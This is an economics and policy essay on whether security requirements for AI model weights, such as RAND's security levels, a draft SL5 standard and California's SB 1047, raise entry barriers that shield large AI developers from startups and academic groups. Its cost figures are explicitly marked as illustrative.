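# Do Security Requirements for AI Models Protect Large Developers from Competition?

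## How a compliance cost can keep competitors out

Security requirements for AI models are legal or contractual duties to guard a trained model against theft and tampering. They centre on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Critics object that guarding the weights may cost a small developer as much as a large one, so a rule that a giant company can easily afford could end a startup or a university project. They call such a rule a regulatory moat because it protects established firms from new competitors. Whether they are right depends on who has to pay and how large the cost is compared with a new developer's other costs.

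### Why a developer may guard its weights too little

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Developers invest heavily in data, algorithms and computing power to produce them, and a thief gets the result without that investment. Theft can also cause harm well beyond the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), potentially without any of the mitigations. A thief has no reputation or commercial licence to lose. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the case for costly protection has rested more on how large a loss could be than on past thefts.

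A thief's gain also depends on the cost of running the stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing power used for training stops growing while the amount used to run models grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to serve users at scale would still have to pay to run the model, and stealing the weights would save only the smaller cost of training. If training compute also keeps growing, this argument is much weaker.

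A developer has good reasons to prevent theft, but it counts only its own losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for firms that deploy AI. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L, the firm counts an expected loss of pL. Outsiders lose a further e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, so society's expected loss is (1 + e)pL. Suppose L is $1 billion, e is 3, and a security programme would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The programme is worth $20 million to the firm and $80 million to society. If it costs $50 million, the firm would lose money by buying it and will decline.

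Economists call such a spillover an externality, and the argument is much older than the current AI industry. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest rationally in cybersecurity. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* adds a different cause: clients cannot see how much a firm spends on security, so the firm earns too little reward for spending more. In that model a legal minimum can correct the shortfall. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, apply the spillover argument to protection against the most capable states, where each extra layer costs much more and most of the benefit goes to society. (Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose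 the interest.)

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading laboratories have published voluntary security commitments and have the money to keep them, but that a laboratory may hold back on security if it believes its rivals are doing the same. A rule that binds every laboratory removes that excuse. The paper also warns that overly strict standards may favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out, so a rule that corrects underinvestment in security could also create a new market failure by weakening competition.

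### What counts as an entry barrier

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, while a variable cost rises with output. The salary of a head of security is mostly fixed, and the electricity a model uses to answer users is variable. A fixed cost of $20 million comes to $20 per customer for a firm with a million customers and $1 for a firm with twenty million. Some fixed costs are also sunk, which means the firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market. This is true of most of the cost of a purpose-built secure facility that nobody else wants.

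An entry barrier is, loosely, a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market, but economists have never agreed on a more precise definition. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares the two main definitions. Joe Bain defined barriers by how far established firms can, in the long run, hold their prices above the lowest achievable average cost without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that new firms must bear but established firms do not.

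A security rule that cost every developer $20 million would not be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, because incumbents would pay it too. It might well be one under Bain's definition, because the cost could leave too little profit to attract another firm, and incumbents could then charge more.

A small model by Schmalensee shows why the difference matters. Demand is Q = 1 − P, firms compete by choosing quantities, production costs nothing, and each entrant must sink a cost Fₑ. The market has room for N entrants beside one incumbent if Fₑ < 1/(N + 2)². If the unit is $1 billion, a lone seller earns $250 million before its sunk cost, two sellers earn $111 million each, three earn $62.5 million each and four earn $40 million each. If entry costs $50 million, the incumbent will face two entrants. A $20 million compliance cost raises the cost of entry to $70 million, so the incumbent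 will face only one entrant and the price will be a third higher. The second entrant would stay out even if the incumbent had paid the same $20 million, or ten times as much, because the incumbent's sunk cost doesn't affect the entrant's profit.

The critics' complaint therefore makes most sense in Bain's terms, and replying that "the big laboratories have to comply too" does not answer it. American courts have disagreed about what counts as a barrier. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) cites a 1984 decision that treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier, and a 1986 decision that used Stigler's definition to find no barriers in insurance. The paper proposes separating an "economic" barrier, which is Stigler's, from an "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the same entry had happened at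 once. Sunk costs can delay entry when the future is uncertain, because a firm cannot recover the money once it is spent and may learn by waiting a year whether the market is worth entering. Because AI moves so fast, a year's delay might matter almost as much as exclusion.

In Schmalensee's model, having fewer entrants hurts customers by raising prices. But it can also reduce waste, because each new firm duplicates the sunk spending and wins many of its customers from other firms. Losing an entrant therefore doesn't necessarily hurt the economy as a whole, which weakens the critics' argument.

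### When incumbents gain from a rule

If a rule can keep competitors out, incumbents have a motive to ask for it. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: direct subsidies, control over entry by new rivals, policies that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

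People now call this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, his most famous line is overstated. His own evidence is also more mixed than that line. When the American government allocated oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. That reasoning would also explain why some AI laws exempt small developers.

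Sam Peltzman, another economist of regulation, later put forward a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still carry administrative costs that large firms handle far better. His examples are American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which he connects with the exit of many smaller banks. In this version, a rule can keep entrants out even if nobody lobbied for it, and heavy lobbying by a company does not prove that a rule will keep anyone out.

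The mechanics come from Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They consider a dominant firm surrounded by a fringe of small competitors, and observe that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. But the dominant firm can profit even when its own bill is large. It gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost:

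ΔMC(fringe) ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)] > ΔAC(dominant)

The left side is the price rise when the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) goes up and the dominant firm keeps its output constant. ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, εₛ measures how strongly the fringe's supply responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share.

Suppose the dominant firm sells 1,000 units and the fringe sells 250, with a demand elasticity ε of 0.3 and a fringe supply elasticity εₛ of 3. A rule adds $6 to the cost of each fringe unit and $3 to the cost of each of the dominant firm's. At those outputs, the fringe pays $1,500 and the dominant firm pays $3,000. But the price rises by $4 per unit, which brings the dominant firm an extra $4,000 in revenue and leaves it $1,000 ahead. In the formula, the price rise shrinks towards zero as the dominant firm's market share σ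 approaches 1, because a tiny fringe has little effect on the price.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) explicitly treats a regulation as something a firm might try to influence, and finds that price and total welfare can each rise or fall.

That model works through marginal costs, but many security costs are fixed. A yearly audit, for example, adds nothing to the cost of serving one more user. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that an incumbent can still gain, because a higher fixed cost can make a rival leave the market or never enter it. In the earlier example, two sellers earn $111 million each, and one alone would earn $250 million. After fixed costs of $70 million, each of the two clears $41 million. Suppose a new rule adds $45 million to the rival's fixed costs and $100 million to the incumbent's. The rival would now lose money, so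 it drops out. The incumbent earns $250 million, pays $170 million in fixed costs, and clears $80 million, nearly double its earlier profit, even though the rule costs it more than twice what it would have cost the rival.

This strategy works only if the rival believes that the incumbent will stay in the market. It also fails if neither firm leaves. A rule that added $20 million to each firm's costs would reduce both firms' profits without driving either out.

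### The entry condition and what the cases can test

All of this reduces to one comparison. Let E[π] be the profit a new developer expects before paying its entry costs, K the ordinary cost of entry (computing power, data, staff) and F the extra cost of complying with a security rule. The developer enters if

E[π] ≥ K + F

The rule shuts out only projects whose expected profit E[π] covers K but not K + F. Projects expected to earn more than that enter anyway, and those expected to earn less than K would have stayed out without the rule. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model of an incumbent and an entrant. In that model, a fixed cost that both firms bear cancels out when they are compared, as long as both are active, and it affects competition only when it is large enough to change which firms take part.

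The effect of F also depends on its size relative to K and to expected revenue. If F is $20 million and K is $1 billion, the rule raises the profit a developer needs by 2%. If K is $10 million, the rule triples the profit needed. Expected revenue matters because it eventually has to cover F, and $20 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year but half the revenue of a company that sells $40 million.

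F should include only the costs that the rule adds. Most developers would secure their weights to some degree without any law, and that spending belongs in K. Compliance may also raise E[π], for example by making theft less likely or by attracting customers who trust a certificate. Estimates of compliance costs that ignore both points will be too high.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, as an assumption it sets out to examine, the view that compliance costs prove fatal to startups living on venture capital. For weight security, that view needs four things to be true:

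1. **The cost is largely fixed.** If it grows with the number of staff, data centres or copies of the weights, small developers pay less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hardware, software, personnel and facilities among the investments needed, and at least some of those grow with the firm.
2. **The cost is large beside the entrant's other costs.** This is the ratio of F to K, together with the share of expected revenue that F would absorb.
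3. **The rule reaches entrants.** Many rules apply only above a threshold of computing power, revenue or spending. For a developer below the threshold, F is zero unless customers or investors demand compliance anyway.
4. **The entrant cannot buy or share compliance more cheaply.** A startup that rents computing power from a provider with an approved system may inherit much of the provider's security for a fee, which turns a fixed cost into something closer to a variable one.

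If any one of these conditions fails, the compliance cost does little or nothing to keep that developer out. The effect will also differ between kinds of entrant, which public debate tends to group together as "small firms".

A startup at the frontier is trying to train a model about as capable as the best available, which is roughly how Mitch and colleagues define a frontier developer. The rule almost certainly applies to it, even if it has few employees or little revenue. But its K is so large that F would also have to be very large to keep it out. Timing is probably the bigger worry, since the startup must pay for security before it has sold much, and investors may not wait.

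By contrast, startups below the frontier train smaller models or adapt other people's, so K is modest and a fixed F could easily be much larger. Whether F keeps them from competing depends almost entirely on the third condition and on what happens to a company that grows past the threshold.

Academic groups do not fit the formula because they have no E[π]. A university laboratory needs a grant that covers K + F, and it cannot recover F through higher prices. Few academic groups can afford to train frontier models, so a rule limited to those models would rarely apply to them as developers. It could still hurt them if companies responded by giving outside researchers less access to weights. A group that wants to publish its weights could not do so under a rule that required it to keep them secret, however large its budget.

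## What it costs to protect model weights

The entry condition depends on F, the cost that a security rule adds, and there seems to be no public figure for it. The best alternative is to look at what each level of protection requires, work out which costs grow with the developer's size, and compare the total with the cost of training a model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and assigned defences to each level accordingly. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams and says they are not a compliance regime.

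| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption, access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training | May be one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests | Someone on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, dedicated machines, no direct reading of weights, background checks | 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger |
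| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware | About 100 or more |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or purpose-built secure devices, armed guards, nobody working alone | No figure |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of ordinary good security practice, and a small developer can buy much of it. Storing the weights with a standard cloud provider meets SL2's requirement for guarded data centres, and an outside contractor can supply the on-call team. RAND advises small organisations to rely on established security products, because tools they build themselves are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

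SL3 is a bigger change because it guards against theft by employees. Researchers can no longer read the weights directly and instead work through a vetted interface, on a server that limits how much data comes out, or in an isolated room. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 work in the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals break these rules because they need full access to the weights.

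At SL4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet this level, though "a more boutique service" might. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review, so the developer would have to put great effort into securing it or write a replacement.

Developers could not meet SL5 when RAND described it in 2024, partly because it required devices that nobody had built. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), they could now use proven technology to build SL5 sites, but only for running finished models. The software on these sites would be fixed and their outside connections limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

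The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Any cost estimate above SL3 is therefore partly a guess about which measures are necessary.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The project aims to let American laboratories put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, with a target of 2028 or 2029. It is meant to defend against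 an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The first cost is construction, because anything connected to protected models must sit inside rooms built to parts of the standard that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows except where safety codes require them and with shielding to stop radio signals from leaking out. Racks that process the protected models need their own 100-decibel shielding, which cuts the power of a stray signal by a factor of ten billion.

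Hardware takes just as long. The draft calls for AI chips that can lock out the computer they are plugged into, encrypt what they send each other, resist physical tampering and run only approved code. Current chips don't meet this standard. A developer must negotiate with manufacturers years ahead because these features have to be designed in before production. A large customer can do that much more easily than a startup, although anyone may be able to buy the chips once they exist.

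The draft also caps the bandwidth out of the "weight enclave", the isolated area that holds the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attack can steal more than 10 gigabytes. The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap. It confines each enclave to a single building, and anything too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites. That would be a serious loss for a company that trains this way but wouldn't affect one that trains in a single building.

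The whole SL5 network is cut off from outside networks, so a developer could not sell access to a model directly from it. The draft assumes that by the time SL5 matters, the most valuable use of a model will be automating the developer's own research. An established laboratory could accept the limit on sales because it has other products to sell, but a startup whose only income comes from one model might not survive it.

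The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft. If a regulator made it compulsory, incumbents would have helped write the rule. But both officials are among the few people who know how a frontier laboratory works, so their involvement is only weak evidence of bias.

### Which costs grow with the developer

The clearest fixed cost is the security team. RAND's rule for SL3 is a team equal to 5% of headcount, with a minimum of about 24 people. That minimum is 80% of the headcount of a 30-person company and 24% of a 100-person one, and it exceeds 5% for any company with fewer than 480 employees. At SL4, the minimum rises to about 100, which would nearly double the size of a 100-person company that had no security staff. A company with more than 2,000 employees would already need at least 100 under the SL3 rule, so it might not have to hire anyone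 to meet the SL4 minimum.

Much of the engineering cost is also fixed. Designing a secure facility, rewriting software and hiring an elite team to attack the system cost roughly the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, so laboratories have to improvise their own controls. This is one reason every developer now pays separately. A shared standard or shared facilities could spread the cost.

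Other costs rise with computing capacity, because more chips need more shielded racks, encrypted connections and guarded floor space. Delay also costs more at a larger site. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over $5 million per megawatt. If secure construction added a year, that loss could exceed the price of many of the security measures.

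Limits on outgoing data grow more expensive with the number of users. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests limiting each year's outgoing data to 5% of the size of the weights. For a model of 1 terabyte, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 8 billion words at six bytes each. A company with 100 million users could send each of them about 80 words a year from one installation, so it would need a great many installations or a way to send less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers some relief, because text compresses much better than weights do. It also describes having the strongest model only answer short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits, and some thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

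Other costs grow with the number of staff. Under the SL5 draft, every employee fills in a long background disclosure, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. The draft also requires two people with top clearance to be present in the protected rooms. Doing this around the clock takes at least nine people per site working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness, so even this cost has a fixed minimum.

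Slower work may be the largest staff cost and the hardest to measure. Thiergart (2025), who was co-leading the task force at the time, warned in the talk *Security* that dividing up information as strictly as American government programmes do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs". Government clearances are also too slow for the industry, and many of its technical staff are not American citizens. In absolute terms a large laboratory loses more, because RAND's limit of 100 people with access to the output-limited server would hardly affect a company of 30 but would shut out most researchers at a company of 5,000. But a small team has more trouble separating duties, because the same few people do everything.

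A rule that covers only weights avoids some of this burden. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the research ideas behind a model, some of which a thief can learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Protecting these ideas from the most capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. Weights are a very large file, which a developer can secure without restricting everyone who knows how the model was made.

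### The few published figures

RAND gives staffing numbers but no price for any level, saying only that an SL4 developer should devote a "nonnegligible portion" of its annual budget to information security. The SL5 draft has no prices either. There seem to be no public data on how security spending varies with an AI developer's size, so RAND's staffing rule is the best available evidence of economies of scale.

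The only published cost estimate for SL5 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Under its plan for a national security sprint, full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them, and companies would help run them. The figure is hard to use here because it combines the cost of security, which belongs in F, with the cost of building very large data centres, which does not. It does suggest that a startup couldn't build such a site alone.

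*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start. That could favour an entrant building its first data centre over an incumbent with dozens of older ones. But most startups rent their computing power, so they can't build security into the data centres they use.

### An illustrative example

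Suppose three developers must protect their weights. An academic group has 20 people and spends $5 million a year, including $2 million on computing. A startup has 100 people and spends $200 million a year, including $150 million on computing. A large laboratory has 5,000 people and spends $20 billion a year, including $16 billion on computing.

Every price in this example is invented. Only the size of the SL3 security team comes from RAND.

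- **SL3:** Each member of the security team costs $400,000 a year. Outside testing and tools add $5 million, protected hardware adds 2% of computing costs, and vetting and training add $10,000 per employee.
- **SL5:** The facility, the security team and custom engineering cost $300 million a year. Protected hardware adds 15% of computing costs, and vetting and slower work add $100,000 per employee.

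At SL3, the startup pays $9.6 million for its 24 security staff, $5 million for testing and tools, $3 million for hardware and $1 million for vetting and training. The total of $18.6 million is about 9% of its budget.

In the second version of the example, most of the cost scales with computing. A provider builds the secure facility, employs most of the security staff and recovers the money through the price of computing. Each developer still has a fixed cost, but it is only $2 million at SL3 or $20 million at SL5. The surcharge on computing rises so that the large laboratory's total bill is the same as in the first version.

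| Security as a share of yearly budget | Academic group | Startup | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, large fixed cost | 300% | 9% | 2.4% |
| SL3, mostly scaling with computing | 45% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| SL5, large fixed cost | 6,000% | 166% | 16% |
| SL5, mostly scaling with computing | 450% | 28% | 16% |

With large fixed costs, the startup spends more on SL5 than on everything else combined. If the provider spreads those costs, the burden is still heavy but would no longer clearly put the startup out of business. The result depends heavily on the fixed cost being $300 million. If it were $1 billion, the large laboratory's share would rise only from 16% to about 20%, while the startup's would triple to more than 500%.

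The academic group can afford only the cheapest version of either level on its own premises, and even that takes nearly half its budget. If it needs to work on a model that requires SL3, it will almost certainly have to use someone else's secure system.

The burden is quite different for a frontier startup with 200 employees and a budget of $2 billion, $1.7 billion of it for computing. Assuming large fixed costs, SL3 would cost 2.5% of its budget, almost the same share as the large laboratory pays, because the startup spends far more on computing than on its security team. SL5 would cost 29%, which could well decide whether investors back the startup.

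These shares overstate F, because they include security that the developer would have bought anyway. The staffing floor may also be out of date, because RAND set it in 2024 and AI agents can now do more of the routine monitoring and testing. But attackers have the same tools, so a smaller team may not be enough.

### Security compared with the cost of training

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The startup's fixed cost at SL3 in the example, $14.6 million a year, would be 19% of the GPT-4 figure and about 7% of the Gemini Ultra figure. Frontier developers now work on a much larger scale. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate implies that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and IAPS reports that American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars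 a year. The fixed cost of SL3 would be about 1.5% of a $1 billion training budget, and the assumed fixed cost of SL5 would be 30%.

At the frontier, computing power is a far higher barrier than SL3, though SL5 might add substantially to that barrier. Below the frontier, security can be the higher barrier. A company that trains a specialised model for $5 million would pay almost three times as much for SL3 as for training.

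Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at a lower cost than two or more could. High fixed costs make this more likely. Training a model is expensive, and the cost is fixed because the developer pays it once and can then serve many customers with the same model. Fixed security costs also make a natural monopoly more likely, but for frontier developers at SL3 the added effect looks small because training costs so much more.

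A startup can also spread out its spending on computing power more easily than its spending on security. It can rent a little computing power, show investors a result and then rent more. But a third of a security team wouldn't meet the security requirements, so the startup has to pay for security early and all at once. If training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper while the minimum cost of security stays the same, security will take up a growing share of the cost of entry.

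### Do large laboratories face the heavier burden?

One reply to the critics is that attackers want the best models most, so the largest laboratories need the most protection. RAND's account of state attackers supports this. Even the most advanced states carry out their best-resourced operations infrequently, and they are unlikely to use one to steal a mediocre model similar to one they can download for free. A sensible rule would therefore require less of developers behind the frontier. Large laboratories also have more employees to bribe, more software to exploit and more places where a copy of the weights might be left, which reduces their economies of scale.

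This helps most startups and academic groups, but not a small company with a frontier model. Attackers care about what the model can do, and a company's size matters to them only because a smaller company may have weaker defences, which would make it a better target than a larger company with an equally capable model.

Another reply is that strict security would hurt the incumbents too, which is one reason they have not adopted it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of an older talk, says that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, and that this gives companies the wrong incentives. IFP, like Mitch and colleagues, blames competition between laboratories. Some people conclude that protecting against states would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls that view reasonable but argues that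 the effort is sometimes worth it, particularly for weights.

A lack of money does not seem to explain the incumbents' reluctance. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that February and OpenAI at $852 billion that March. If the main burden of SL5 is lost speed, a law that imposed it only on the most capable models would slow the leaders and give the companies behind them a chance to catch up. Any of those companies that reached the threshold would still face a formidable obstacle.

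The leading laboratories are well short of SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 a year later, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. These are outsiders' judgments, and laboratories publish too little for anyone to check them properly. According to the same essay, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that a laboratory can have many of the right measures and still be breached.

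If the leading developers are near SL3, they have much less reason to fear a law that requires SL3 than one that requires SL5. They have already paid for most of SL3, so they could support the law at little cost, while a new frontier developer would have to build that security from scratch. On the example's figures, though, the law would not keep out a rival with $2 billion to spend. It would endanger the $200 million startup, but only if it applied to that startup.

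## California's Senate Bill 1047 and the dispute over startups

The main dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was whether its security requirements would apply to startups. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Most of the arguments had already appeared in 2023, in the debate over whether to license AI developers.

### The licensing debate of 2023

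In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to set, but he preferred one based on what a model could do. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted to spare startups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Another witness, Gary Marcus, called this danger regulatory capture, in which a rule achieves little except to "keep out the little players".

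The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied a month later in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that the lobbying for it could be seen as regulatory capture. They also doubted that licensing would work for long, because they estimated that anyone could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million, and costs were falling quickly.

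The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz later led the campaign against SB 1047, compared AI regulation to Prohibition. He distinguished "Baptists", who sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, from "bootleggers", who stood to get rich from a ban (Fortune, 2023). Brookings, a think tank, criticized Altman's licensing plan for almost the opposite reason, arguing that licensing was especially inadequate if it covered only the largest efforts.

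### What the bill required

Under SB 1047, developers would write their own safety rules, hire auditors to check them, and answer to the state's attorney general. The bill did not create a licence. Wiener (2024), the state senator who wrote it, said he had personally rejected that idea, along with automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new data, took on the full duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the compute thresholds every year, but it could not change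 the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

| Duty | What the developer had to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, starting before training | Security |
| Incident reports | Report stolen or escaped weights and other safety incidents within 72 hours | Security and safety |
| Shutdown | Be able to halt training and every copy under its control | Safety |
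| Written protocol | Set out its safety and security procedures, follow them and review them yearly | Security and safety |
| Testing and safeguards | Check whether the model could enable catastrophes such as mass casualties, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable | Safety |
| Audit and statement | Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance | Security and safety |

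Critics usually treated the bill's requirements as a single burden. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), for example, listed cybersecurity, written protocols, yearly reviews and audits together as "expensive and burdensome to comply with". But much of what critics feared, such as liability for misuse and the shutdown requirement, has little to do with protecting model weights. A law that required only cybersecurity would avoid those objections.

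That duty could still have been expensive, because the bill did not specify how much security it required. Protections had to be "reasonable" and appropriate to the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. That description fits the state-backed groups that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop, but a court might have decided that SL3 was reasonable for a young company. In the previous section's invented example, SL3 costs about 9% of a startup's $200 million budget and SL5 costs 166%, so the interpretation of "reasonable" could decide whether the startup survived.

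The bill also gave incumbents some influence over what counted as reasonable care, because a court would consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If the large laboratories improved their security, a startup with a comparable model would be under pressure to match them. This is close to the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, in which a dominant firm gains by raising its rivals' costs. The comparison was one of several factors, and Andreessen Horowitz did not mention it in its letter, but it is one of the better reasons to suspect that the bill could have protected large developers from competition.

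The bill's maximum fines rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for later violations. If the computing power cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which had no such cap.

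### Would startups have had to comply?

The startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, and more than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports the signatories' claim that the bill could "undermine competition".

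Wiener's main answer, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), was that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". He wrote that he had added the $100 million minimum to avoid covering startups by accident, and that no publicly released model had yet used 10²⁶ operations. The bill's direct compliance cost (F in the entry condition) would have been zero for a company below the thresholds, which answers the cost objection for nearly every company that adapts models or trains small ones.

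Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of computing power used for one model, and startups also spend money on staff, experiments and other models. The startup in the previous section's example spends $150 million a year on computing, so the bill would apply only if more than two-thirds of that went to a single model.

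Some startups do spend that much, and Wiener's answer was wrong for them because the bill had no exemption based on a company's age, revenue or number of employees. A new company building a frontier model would have had the same duties as Google, and would have needed its security in place before training began.

The threshold would also have given growing companies a reason to stay just below it. A startup planning to spend $95 million on computing might consider spending another $10 million. If it had no security programme and SL3 cost it $18.6 million a year, as in the earlier example, the extra computing would raise its first-year costs by $28.6 million. It might well train a smaller model instead. This incentive would be weaker, though still present, for a startup that already had decent security.

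Fine-tuning was another weak point in Wiener's case, because a well-funded startup could have been covered without training a model from scratch. Under the final text, a company that modified someone else's model became a developer only if it passed the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million, then reaching that threshold cost $30 million. A startup that spent $1 million adapting a model had no duties under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz claimed on August 2, before the final amendments, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the final text doesn't support that reading.

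### Would the thresholds have caught more companies over time?

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would reach more small developers as AI improved. Midha expected more efficient algorithms to soon let models trained with far less computing match the abilities of a 10²⁶-operation model, so the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models". This seems backwards, because a developer that needs fewer operations is more likely to stay below a threshold measured in operations.

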